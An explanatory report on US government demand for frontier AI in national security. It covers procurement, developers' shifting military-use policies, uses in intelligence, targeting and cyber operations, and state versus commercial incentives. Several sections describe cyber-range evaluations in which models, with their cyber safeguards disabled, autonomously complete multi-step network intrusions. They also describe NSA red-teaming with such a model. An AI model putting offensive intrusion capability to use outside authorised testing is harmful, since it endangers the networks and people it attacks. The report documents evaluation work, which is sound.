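# Government demand for frontier AI in national security, and how state incentives differ from commercial ones

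## Who buys frontier AI for national security, and who makes it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and other security bodies want these models, and private companies make most of them. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. They build mainly for businesses and consumers, so governments usually buy access to a model already trained for other customers.

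Most of the public evidence comes from the United States. President Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in military and intelligence work, uses the phrase "national security enterprise" for the American buyers as a group. The phrase covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that runs national security systems or otherwise has a security role. The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which its current leadership calls the Department of War.

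### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, a developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text and has it repeatedly predict the next fragment of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the same mistakes less likely. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The developer then trains the network further, on worked examples and ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for the US Congress by Harris and Cho, emphasises that one model, pretrained on large datasets, serves many applications.

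When training ends, the model's weights are a file. A company loads the file onto chips in a data centre, a user sends a question, and the model computes a reply one fragment at a time. Running the model this way normally leaves its weights unchanged, so it does not become more capable just because a million soldiers ask it questions. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can also run the model.

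*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind researcher who said that models such as Google's Gemini are still too slow and too large to run inside something like a drone. Harris and Cho list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations as uses of Anthropic's Claude models in US security agencies, and a distant data centre can support all three.

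A technology is "dual-use" if it suits both civilian and military purposes. Bowne (2023) calls AI the "quintessential" case in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis on Pentagon procurement. The overlap is unusually complete for frontier models. A centrifuge or a rocket motor needs some redesign to move between civilian and military work, but a model that summarises a company's contracts can summarise intercepted messages with a change of instructions.

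### Why a classified network needs its own copy

An ordinary customer's questions travel over the internet to a data centre shared with many other customers, but a government cannot send secrets that way. The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, as DW explains, and the Pentagon grades cloud computing environments by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Levels 6 and 7 are for classified networks. To offer a model on those networks, a supplier has to install it on separate computers with no ordinary connection to the public internet, and officials have to approve the installation before anyone uses it.

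Keeping government systems separate from commercial ones slows work and limits features, even below the classified levels. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work, in December 2025 for a potential audience of more than 3 million troops, civilian staff and contractors. One official with access to it told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software or to an inbox, and could not build agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps.

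That account comes from one anonymous user, and the Pentagon's own is more positive. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a War Department press release of May 2026, claimed that 1.3 million people had used the portal in five months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. The word "agent" may mean different things in the two accounts, and people who used the portal once may not rely on it. Still, the White House evidently accepts that a lag exists, since Trump told agencies in NSPM-11 to close the "capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce.

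### The buyers and the sellers

The armed forces are the largest group of users. Much of their use is office work. Vincent reports that the military version of ChatGPT supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms. Intelligence agencies buy models for more sensitive work. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Anthropic had made a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for agencies that handle classified information, and that the company expected these agencies to use the models for intelligence analysis, threat assessment and strategic planning.

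Agencies with cyber missions use models to find and analyse threats, and some also want them for offensive operations. NSPM-11 describes the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and defends US government systems, as both a user of AI and a protector of the companies that make it. The nuclear-weapons laboratories also buy AI. Anthropic says 10,000 scientists and researchers use Claude daily at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons. The company describes their work as scientific discovery and does not mention weapons.

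On the selling side, the developer is often only one of three companies involved. The Pentagon's release of May 2026 names eight suppliers for its classified networks. OpenAI, Google and Reflection, a start-up that builds open models, train models of their own, and SpaceX is on the list as the supplier of xAI's Grok. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are there chiefly as cloud companies, which own the data centres and already hold many of the security approvals. Nvidia designs the chips. (Some of these firms do more than one job: Google sells both a model and the cloud it runs on.)

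An integrator is a company that builds a developer's model into a working military system, connecting it to the agency's data and adding a user interface. Palantir is the best-known. Its Maven Smart System brings together battlefield and intelligence data for US commands, and in late 2024 Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services began offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud. An analyst using that software may never deal with the developer. The integrator can also switch to another developer's model and keep the rest of its system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that all of the Palantir work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier, after a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use. Vincent quotes him as saying that users liked the replacements better, but Michael is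 a party to that dispute, so his account is weak evidence of user satisfaction.

### From state projects to commercial products

For much of the twentieth century, governments commissioned strategic technology. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Army also paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. The Pentagon's research agency funded ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet. Officials decided what they wanted, paid before anyone knew whether it would work, and had the first right to use the result.

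Frontier AI came about differently. Federal agencies financed a good deal of early academic research on AI, but Bowne observes that industry now funds and advances the technology, mostly for civilian uses. He was writing in early 2023 about AI firms in general, and industry's role is, if anything, larger in frontier AI. OpenAI did not build ChatGPT to a government specification, and Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into the company by January 2024.

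The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, likened the race to adopt AI to the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s, The Intercept (2019) reported. The comparison shows how much the board thought was at stake, but it is misleading about who holds the technology. The government owned the bomb in 1945, whereas in 2026 it uses AI under the seller's terms of service. The seller designed the product for other people and improves it on its own schedule. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan saw "huge risks" in this because Google had neither trained nor evaluated its general-purpose models specifically for surveillance or weapons. The first trouble, however, arose because the staff of such companies had not applied to work for an arms maker.

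### How developers came to accept military work

Project Maven began as a Pentagon effort to apply computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image, to the large volume of video from drones. Google joined in September 2017. The reporter Kate Conger told PBS that Google's task was to mark objects in the footage, such as cars, buildings and people. The software was far narrower than a frontier model, but it mattered because it could inform the choice of targets.

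The contract became public in March 2018. In April, about 4,000 employees signed a letter to Google's chief executive (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). They asked for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology" (Trajectory Magazine, *Google to Separate from Project Maven*). About a dozen people resigned in May. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). Google then published principles pledging not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms.

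Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is limited evidence that AI companies are reluctant to do military work. Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts, as The Intercept (2018) noted on the day of the announcement, and rival technology companies had wanted the Maven work. Bowne later surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at commercial AI firms and found that they generally regarded the Pentagon as an attractive customer and that procurement rules were among the largest obstacles. Project Maven carried on without Google, and the Maven Smart System grew out of it.

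OpenAI began with a broader ban than Google's. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed that the company then deleted the reference to the military but kept a rule against using its service to develop or use weapons. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, objected that a weapon cannot be separated from the command system around it, so a firm that supports the system while disclaiming the weapon is being disingenuous. Her objection is relevant to most of the policies that followed, since developers have tended to prohibit particular uses without prohibiting the surrounding military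 work.

In June 2024 Anthropic described contractual exceptions to its general usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including warning of possible military action. A single unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2025) said that by October 2025 the company also planned to let customers such as the Pentagon conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop. The source attributed this to models having become more capable and more reliable.

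Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025 (Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). In a blog post with the new principles, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote of a "global competition" for AI leadership (Fortune, 2025). On 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all frontier developers (CDAO, 2025). By then, Google and OpenAI had both removed the wording that would have made such a deal awkward. Each company gave its own reason for the change, and outsiders cannot tell how much the prospect of government business also influenced the decision.

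Staff protested again in 2026, with less effect. When Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, close to 600 employees signed an open letter, and the number later reached about a thousand. Google kept the deal. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining position and that the company had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Google could also point out that its competitors had already signed deals.

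OpenAI still limits some military uses of its technology. In principles published in July 2026, it said that its Pentagon contracts rule out using the technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, OpenAI has not restored its old blanket ban on military use, and Google and Anthropic have also signed Pentagon contracts.

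### Three things a government can want

Talk of "government demand for AI" runs together three separate wants, and evidence for one of them often gets cited as evidence for another.

Governments may want to adopt models that already exist, which requires licences, secure computers, approvals and staff training. The July 2025 contracts fit this category because the CDAO announced them as a way to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI and develop agents for its missions, not as funding for new frontier models. Custom versions such as Claude Gov are a borderline case, since the developer adjusts a model to suit an agency but does not advance frontier capabilities by doing so.

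A government can also want better models than anyone has yet built. That requires capability development, meaning the research, chips and training runs needed to advance the frontier. NSPM-11 contains less on this. Trump ordered a plan for high-security computing facilities to support "next-generation AI systems", and told agencies to prioritise research that makes AI more reliable and controllable. Both measures could help developers build future models, but neither commissions one, and the facilities might only run advanced systems without training them.

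A government may also want to keep a rival from having models as good as its own. It can do this with export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain, and by protecting models against theft. NSPM-11 directs agencies to help willing companies guard their models against spies and against malicious distillation, in which an outsider trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) highlighted both these protections and the memorandum's push for faster use.

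The three wants can conflict, as they did in the summer of 2026, when the US government restricted foreign access to models that it had told its own agencies not to use. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Harris and Cho write that the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of the company's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June.

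## Why militaries and intelligence agencies want more capable models

US officials evidently valued Anthropic's models even while they quarrelled with the company. The value of a better model depends on the job. A clerk filling in a travel claim gains almost nothing from using the newest model instead of last year's, but a team trying to enter a well-defended network may make no progress with the older one.

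Most of the Pentagon's uses of AI do not require the newest models, with cyber operations the main exception. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has not drawn that distinction. He wrote that the Pentagon needs the "latest and greatest" models and cannot work with ones that are months old, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*.

### Intelligence analysis

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects far more intercepted foreign communications and signals from radars and weapons systems each day than its analysts can examine. David Imbordino, who runs the agency's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September 2026 that AI could let analysts "triage so much more" (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). A language model can translate a message, summarise it and estimate whether it matters, so analysts can read the messages ranked most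 important instead of a sample. Imbordino expects work that now takes days or weeks to go much faster, but he was mostly describing plans.

There is some evidence that agencies already use AI this way. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes the technology as particularly valuable for finding intercepts that people had overlooked. It gives no figures for how many intercepts the models have found or how often they raise false alarms.

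Most of this work doesn't require the best model. Small sorting errors do little harm, because a message ranked slightly too low usually still gets read. An agency with a fixed number of chips may also get more from running a modest model on all its material than from running the best model on a tenth of it. The best model is more useful at the end of the process, when an analyst wants to connect fragments from many sources and one wrong inference can spoil the conclusion.

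The agencies are short of chips. Officials told the Times that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips and that the classified networks did not have enough of them. As a result, the CIA and the NSA had trouble even testing those models. By May 2026 the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for computing equipment, but Congress had not yet funded it. The White House was moving $800 million from other budgets to get some of the equipment sooner.

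### Planning and targeting

Military staffs spend much of their time collecting reports, comparing options and writing orders. A side that does this faster can strike a target before it moves, or change its plans before the enemy has reacted to the old ones. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 covers tasks from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

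Official statements show that frontier models are part of this work. Vincent reports that when the Pentagon's Emil Michael described Maven's switch away from Anthropic, he said Maven's users found xAI's Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude. He did not say what the models contribute to any particular strike.

Times reporters wrote that language models were going into systems like Maven, which help personnel choose battlefield targets. They took for granted that US forces had used AI to find targets in Iran, but noted that the Pentagon had not explained precisely how. The Pentagon began moving Maven off Claude only after its break with Anthropic in early 2026, so Claude may well have played some part in Iran, though its presence in the software does not show that it selected or recommended a target there. Al Jazeera has also reported that the US military used Claude in the January 2026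 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That report also leaves Claude's role unclear, since "use" could cover both summarising background documents and choosing where to send troops.

Planning and targeting need a model that is accurate and quick. Accuracy standards ought to be very high, since misreading a report can kill the wrong people, and a model that makes fewer such mistakes is worth paying for. But once several models meet the standard, a commander may sensibly prefer the fastest. Michael praised Grok for its speed and said that each model has different attributes depending on the mission.

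### Logistics and office work

Administrative work has the most users but the least need for frontier models. AI saves each person a little time, across an organisation of some three million people. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring work into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official wanted to force people to learn the skill, so the rule is good evidence that staff use AI but weak evidence that it helps them.

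Connections to other software can matter more here than model quality. The official who worked much faster with Claude at home would probably have gained more from an average model that could read an inbox than from an excellent one that could not.

Some of the military's logistics AI has little to do with frontier models. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy lieutenant's study of how the services buy AI, describes the US Air Force's use of AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance. Such a system can learn from maintenance records and sensor readings, and it does not need a frontier model's ability to write or do mathematics.

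### Weapons and materials research

Research is different because one hard step can hold up a whole project. If only the best model can solve a key equation or propose a workable compound, the second-best model may contribute little. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* mentions that AI models have recently solved century-old problems in mathematics, so it is plausible that they could solve such steps.

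The public evidence of military benefit is thin. Anthropic has not tied Claude's use at Lawrence Livermore to weapons. Courtney lists a Pentagon project, Open Arsenal, that is meant to turn technical intelligence about foreign equipment into new American capabilities faster. Vanguardia's *EU busca el dominio de la IA militar*, a Spanish version of a New York Times report, describes heavy spending on weapons that could operate with less human control. This is mostly AI built into weapons, not AI that does weapons research.

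Physical testing also limits the gain from more capable models. A model may suggest a thousand new alloys in an afternoon, but somebody has to make and test them. Demand for frontier models should therefore be strongest where most of the work is computation.

### Cyber offence and defence

Cyber operations consist largely of computation. Attackers look for vulnerabilities, flaws that let an outsider do something a system's owner did not intend. A flaw the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it.

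Suppose two rival states use the same program, and the first finds a serious flaw in it on Monday. It can tell the maker, who issues a fix, or keep quiet and use the flaw to enter the other state's networks. The second state finds the same flaw on Friday. If the maker has already issued a fix, the second state cannot use the flaw against anyone who installed it. If the first state kept quiet, its spies may have been inside the second state's networks since Monday, and closing the flaw on Friday will not undo the copying they have already done.

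In cyber operations, a state can benefit from even a small lead over a rival's model. If its model finds every flaw the rival's model can find and a few more, the state can fix all the flaws the rival knows about and keep some that the rival cannot find. This advantage depends on the difference between the two models, so it disappears if the rival catches up. Few other military tasks work this way. For example, a model that plans supply routes slightly worse than a rival's still produces usable routes.

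Models search for flaws partly by trial and error, so a weaker model with more attempts will sometimes find one first. Owners are also slow to install fixes, so old flaws remain useful to attackers. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Mythos had found 6,202 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software within about two months. Finding flaws at that rate helps a defender only if someone can fix them at a similar rate.

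### What British tests found

The best public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, may have much to add, but there were reports in June 2026 that it had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd's office asked the White House about those reports.

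AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, shorter exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. It failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial system.

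AISI then tested a later version of the same model, which did better on both ranges (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

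| Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 (a twelfth run stopped early for unrelated reasons) |
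| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

For a state deciding which model to buy, the important comparison is with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time even though OpenAI had released it to the public only in July 2026. An agency that settled for a model a few months old would have failed to take over the network at all, rather than getting slightly worse results.

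Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack: the network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do. They may be a better guide to what a state could do, since a state may be able to negotiate for a model with fewer restrictions.

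Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into well-protected organisations or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Military networks often have such teams. But Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real company networks, and a state at war would be interested in those too.

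### The NSA and Anthropic's models

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, both attacks and defends networks, so it has two reasons to want a model like Mythos. On 19 April 2026 Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the agency was using Mythos Preview even though the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That legal finding lets the government exclude a supplier from certain work.

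Other unnamed officials told the Times in May that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had authorised the NSA to keep using an Anthropic model, and that the two sides were close to signing a classified contract. In early June the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos for its purposes, including offensive ones. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, which relays that report, adds that the agency would neither confirm nor deny it. It was unclear whether anyone had used the model in a live operation.

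Some NSA analysts learned in June that they would lose Mythos 5 because of the government's new export controls, two people told Defense One (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). One of the two thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. By August, with the controls gone, the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, current and former officials told the Times, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The officials said the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and finding out how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

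The work with Mythos was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, but a US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood. A red team often starts with help that a real intruder would lack, so its success is weak evidence of how long the same systems would hold out against a foreign attacker.

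The claim that the NSA has used Mythos to test American networks is well supported, by several news organisations and indirectly by Warner. The evidence that it has used the model against foreign networks is weaker. Officials have described an evaluation of what the model could do, but no public account establishes an actual attack. The agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said on the record only that the NSA wants "access to all the models", without saying which ones it has.

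The NSA's persistence is still good evidence of demand. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be much harder to find and repair weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems, and a recently retired official told the Times that giving it up would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". But the NSA may have wanted the best model it could run rather than the best model overall. Mythos could run on the older chips that the agencies already had, while the newest ChatGPT models could not, and officials described Wiles's decision as a way around the chip shortage.

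### Insurance against surprise

Kosiba's wish to have every model makes more sense as insurance than as a purchase of tools, since no analyst needs them all. Nobody knows beforehand exactly what a new model will be able to do, and developers discover some of its abilities only by testing it. The Times reporters observed that very little of the government's earlier work on AI had anticipated Mythos's abilities. An agency with its own copy of a model can find out what a rival with a similar one could do to it, and start fixing its weaknesses before they are exploited.

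Fear of China sharpens this concern. American experts estimate that China is perhaps six months behind, or less, in developing the most advanced models. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could sharply change cyber threats within months. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, had already said it would be "insane" for spy agencies to lack early access to models with hacking ability, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). (A June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme for such pre-release access.)

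Encryption is an example of why some surprises would be so damaging. Late in 2026 the NSA called recent discoveries by frontier AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to the systems that protect sensitive data. It said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted material to read once they could decrypt it. If a rival succeeded, the victim could not protect that material by catching up later. However, the NSA said in a joint statement with two other US bodies that recent advances in AI posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption.

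Michael also said in September 2026 that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because the model might have been one that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". He said the lead in AI changes hands every month or perhaps every week. A buyer with contracts at several developers can use whichever one is ahead.

This kind of demand is for frontier models, but it can be small in volume. A few expert teams with secure access can learn what a new model makes possible without the Pentagon having to give it to its whole workforce.

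### Do better models make better militaries?

A convincing test would give comparable units the same task, supply them with older and newer models, and set them against an opponent who fights back. AISI kept the task the same on its ranges while changing the model, and the success rate rose from zero to 100%. But the ranges had no active opponent, so they measure a model's skill at one kind of attack rather than military effectiveness.

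The exclusion of Anthropic offers a rougher comparison. Michael said that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models, and he called the change "great". If that is right, no single model was essential to Maven. The NSA, meanwhile, fought to keep Mythos. This contrast fits the view that model quality matters most in cyber operations, but the comparison has serious flaws. Michael had strong reasons to praise the replacements, which were also frontier models, and the NSA had its chip problem.

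Courtney argues that institutions hold back military AI more than the models do. New software needs an "authority to operate", a formal security approval, before it can run on a military network. He writes that approval routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force, while the Pentagon aims to deploy new models within 30 days of public release. In the Army, approval for an office network does not carry over to equipment in the field, so each setting needs a separate assessment.

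Differences in data cause further delay. The services label and store their records differently, so a model trained by one service may need new data before another can use it. Test results may not carry over either. If the Air Force certifies a system that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines, Navy testers are not required to look at the Air Force's evidence.

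The capability lost by waiting for approval can be estimated roughly. In February 2026 AISI calculated that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long an expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the newest models could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long as models three months older could, and 2.4 times as long as models six months older could. AISI's figure comes from a narrow set of exercises and is not a forecast. Even so, a six-month approval would cancel out roughly all of America's estimated lead over China if Chinese forces received their own models without delay.

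Pentagon officials reject the charge that they are slow. One told the Times anonymously that the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. Both accounts could be true if the quick cases involve already approved networks and suppliers.

Courtney's argument also applies less well to frontier models than to older military AI. Several of his examples are specialised systems, such as one trained on sonar recordings, that would need retraining to do anything else. A general-purpose model can often handle an unfamiliar format or label when a user explains it, so better models may reduce the work of integration. People would still have to give the models access to databases and install them on classified networks.

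Pentagon policy could make it harder to measure how much AI helps. Hegseth's January memorandum says that exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI will face a funding review. Commanders therefore have a reason to include AI in every exercise, and less reason to run the same exercise without it for comparison.

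## How a state's incentives differ from a company's

A company can check whether AI is paying for itself by looking at its revenue and costs. Armed forces have no such check, because they sell nothing and may go decades without fighting the war they are preparing for. *Defence acquisition and procurement* (Smith, 2022), an economic study of why weapons tend to arrive late and over budget, notes that Britain once tried and failed to build a measure of defence output like the ones it has for health and education.

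### The two objectives

A company gains when its revenue exceeds its costs. This applies to a developer that sells a model and to a bank that buys one, since the bank wants the model to bring in revenue or cut costs. Several companies can gain at once. If two banks use the same model to process loans more cheaply, both can make more money.

A state that buys a model for security gains from relative advantage, a benefit that depends on being ahead of a rival and disappears if the rival catches up. It also gains by making rare but very large losses less likely, such as defeat in a war or a successful attack on its power grid. Roughly:

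- Company's gain = revenue − cost
- State's gain = value of its lead over rivals − (chance of a disaster × size of the disaster) − cost

Two rival states cannot both be ahead, so one state's lead is a disadvantage for the other. But both can make disasters less likely, for example by fixing flaws in software they both use.

States also buy AI for ordinary reasons. An agency that wants to process travel claims faster has much the same aim as an insurance company, and most of the differences below hardly apply to it.

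### What follows from the two objectives

How much a state gains from a better model depends on who else gets one. If every company's coding model improves by a tenth, they can all benefit because software becomes cheaper to write. But two hostile armies whose models both improve by a tenth may be no safer, even though both have paid for the improvement. Smith compares countries buying weapons to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who says it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place.

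States also care more than companies about how a model performs in a crisis. A company that uses a model thousands of times a day cares mostly about its average performance, because good and bad answers add up over the year. A military model can work well through years of routine use and then fail in the one week when an enemy is jamming networks and planting false reports. A state could reasonably prefer a model that performs worse on average but better in a crisis, but nobody can observe that crisis performance in advance. Smith points out that defence buyers fall back on things they can measure, such as an aircraft's speed or payload, which may not decide a fight.

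A state may also pay more than a company would for a small gain in performance. A company should not pay more for a better model than the extra profit it brings in. A state is limited only by its budget and the other things it could buy. In Smith's illustration, an extra 5% of performance may add 50% to the cost of a weapons system, and a country may still want it if that 5% could decide who wins. He cites an estimate that the unit cost of combat aircraft has grown by 10% a year after inflation. Defence budgets have grown more slowly, so air forces end up with fewer aircraft.

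States and AI developers both keep secrets, but they hide different things. A developer guards its weights and training methods while advertising what its model can do, because customers won't pay for abilities they have never heard of. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) suggests that the need to raise money has even encouraged developers to publicise how dangerous their models might be in cyberattacks. A state that has found a flaw in a rival's network, however, has strong reason to keep it secret. To deter an attack, states sometimes reveal a capability, but they prefer not to explain how it works.

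A company can often measure its mistakes in money. If a shop's chatbot quotes the wrong price once in a thousand conversations, the shop can honour that price and still profit from using the chatbot. A missile strike on the wrong building can kill people, and no payment can reverse that. This suggests that states should tolerate fewer errors than companies, at least where errors kill people. However, waiting for a more reliable model can also lead to deaths if the enemy is already using a less reliable one. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Trump's NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The order still calls for rigorous testing, but it's hard to explain by a lower tolerance for error alone.

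A state also needs a system to be available when fighting starts, whereas a company whose delivery is late normally loses some sales. Smith writes that in combat, expensive equipment that barely meets the requirement may be worth more than something cheaper and better that arrives later. During the Falklands War of 1982, the United States supplied Britain with Sidewinder air-to-air missiles at 48 hours' notice. The Reagan administration was deeply divided over the war, so Smith thinks the missiles might conceivably not have come so quickly.

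States plan to keep their equipment for a long time. The US Air Force has flown the B-52 bomber since 1955 and hopes to keep it flying until 2050. Developers replace frontier models within months and have a commercial reason to retire old ones, which take up chips that could run newer models. A military that has spent half a year testing a model wants that version to stay the same. Wei and Shu (2026) observe in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that even a beneficial update may change the kinds of errors a model makes or the requests it refuses. A state may therefore want a long commitment from a supplier while keeping the freedom to drop any particular model.

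When a system fails, a company's owners can normally lose no more than they invested. Some of the harm may fall on customers or strangers, and the company pays for it only if a court or a contract requires it to. If a military system fails, the state's own soldiers and citizens may die, as may foreigners who had no say in choosing it. Compensation from the supplier would not reverse a defeat in battle. If a developer withdraws its model at a bad moment, the harm to the state may be far greater than the developer's loss of a customer.

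### A choice between two models

In this invented example, model A is worth 95 a year to its user after subtracting its price, but it has a 2% chance of being withdrawn. Model B is worth only 90, but nobody can withdraw it. B might be an open-weight model (one with published weights) running on the user's own computers.

If a company loses A, it loses only that year's value. Its expected value from A is 0.98 × 95, or 93.1, which is more than 90, so it chooses A.

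Suppose a state would lose A in the middle of a crisis, and that this would do 1,000 in damage. Its expected value from A is 93.1 minus 2% of 1,000, or 73.1, so it chooses B even though A is the better model. The state would switch only if A were worth about 112, or about a quarter more than B, since 0.98 × 112.2 − 20 is roughly 90. The company chose A when it was less than 6% better.

With these values, the company should prefer A as long as the chance of withdrawal is below about 5%, while the state should prefer it only if the chance is below about 0.5%.

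B is the better choice for the state at any loss above 155, far less than the 1,000 assumed here. The timing of the withdrawal matters much more. Suppose a crisis comes in one year out of ten and the supplier is no more likely to withdraw the model in that year than in any other. The chance of both happening is then 0.2%, and the expected crisis loss falls from 20 to 2. This raises the state's expected value from A to 91.1, so the state, like the company, should choose A.

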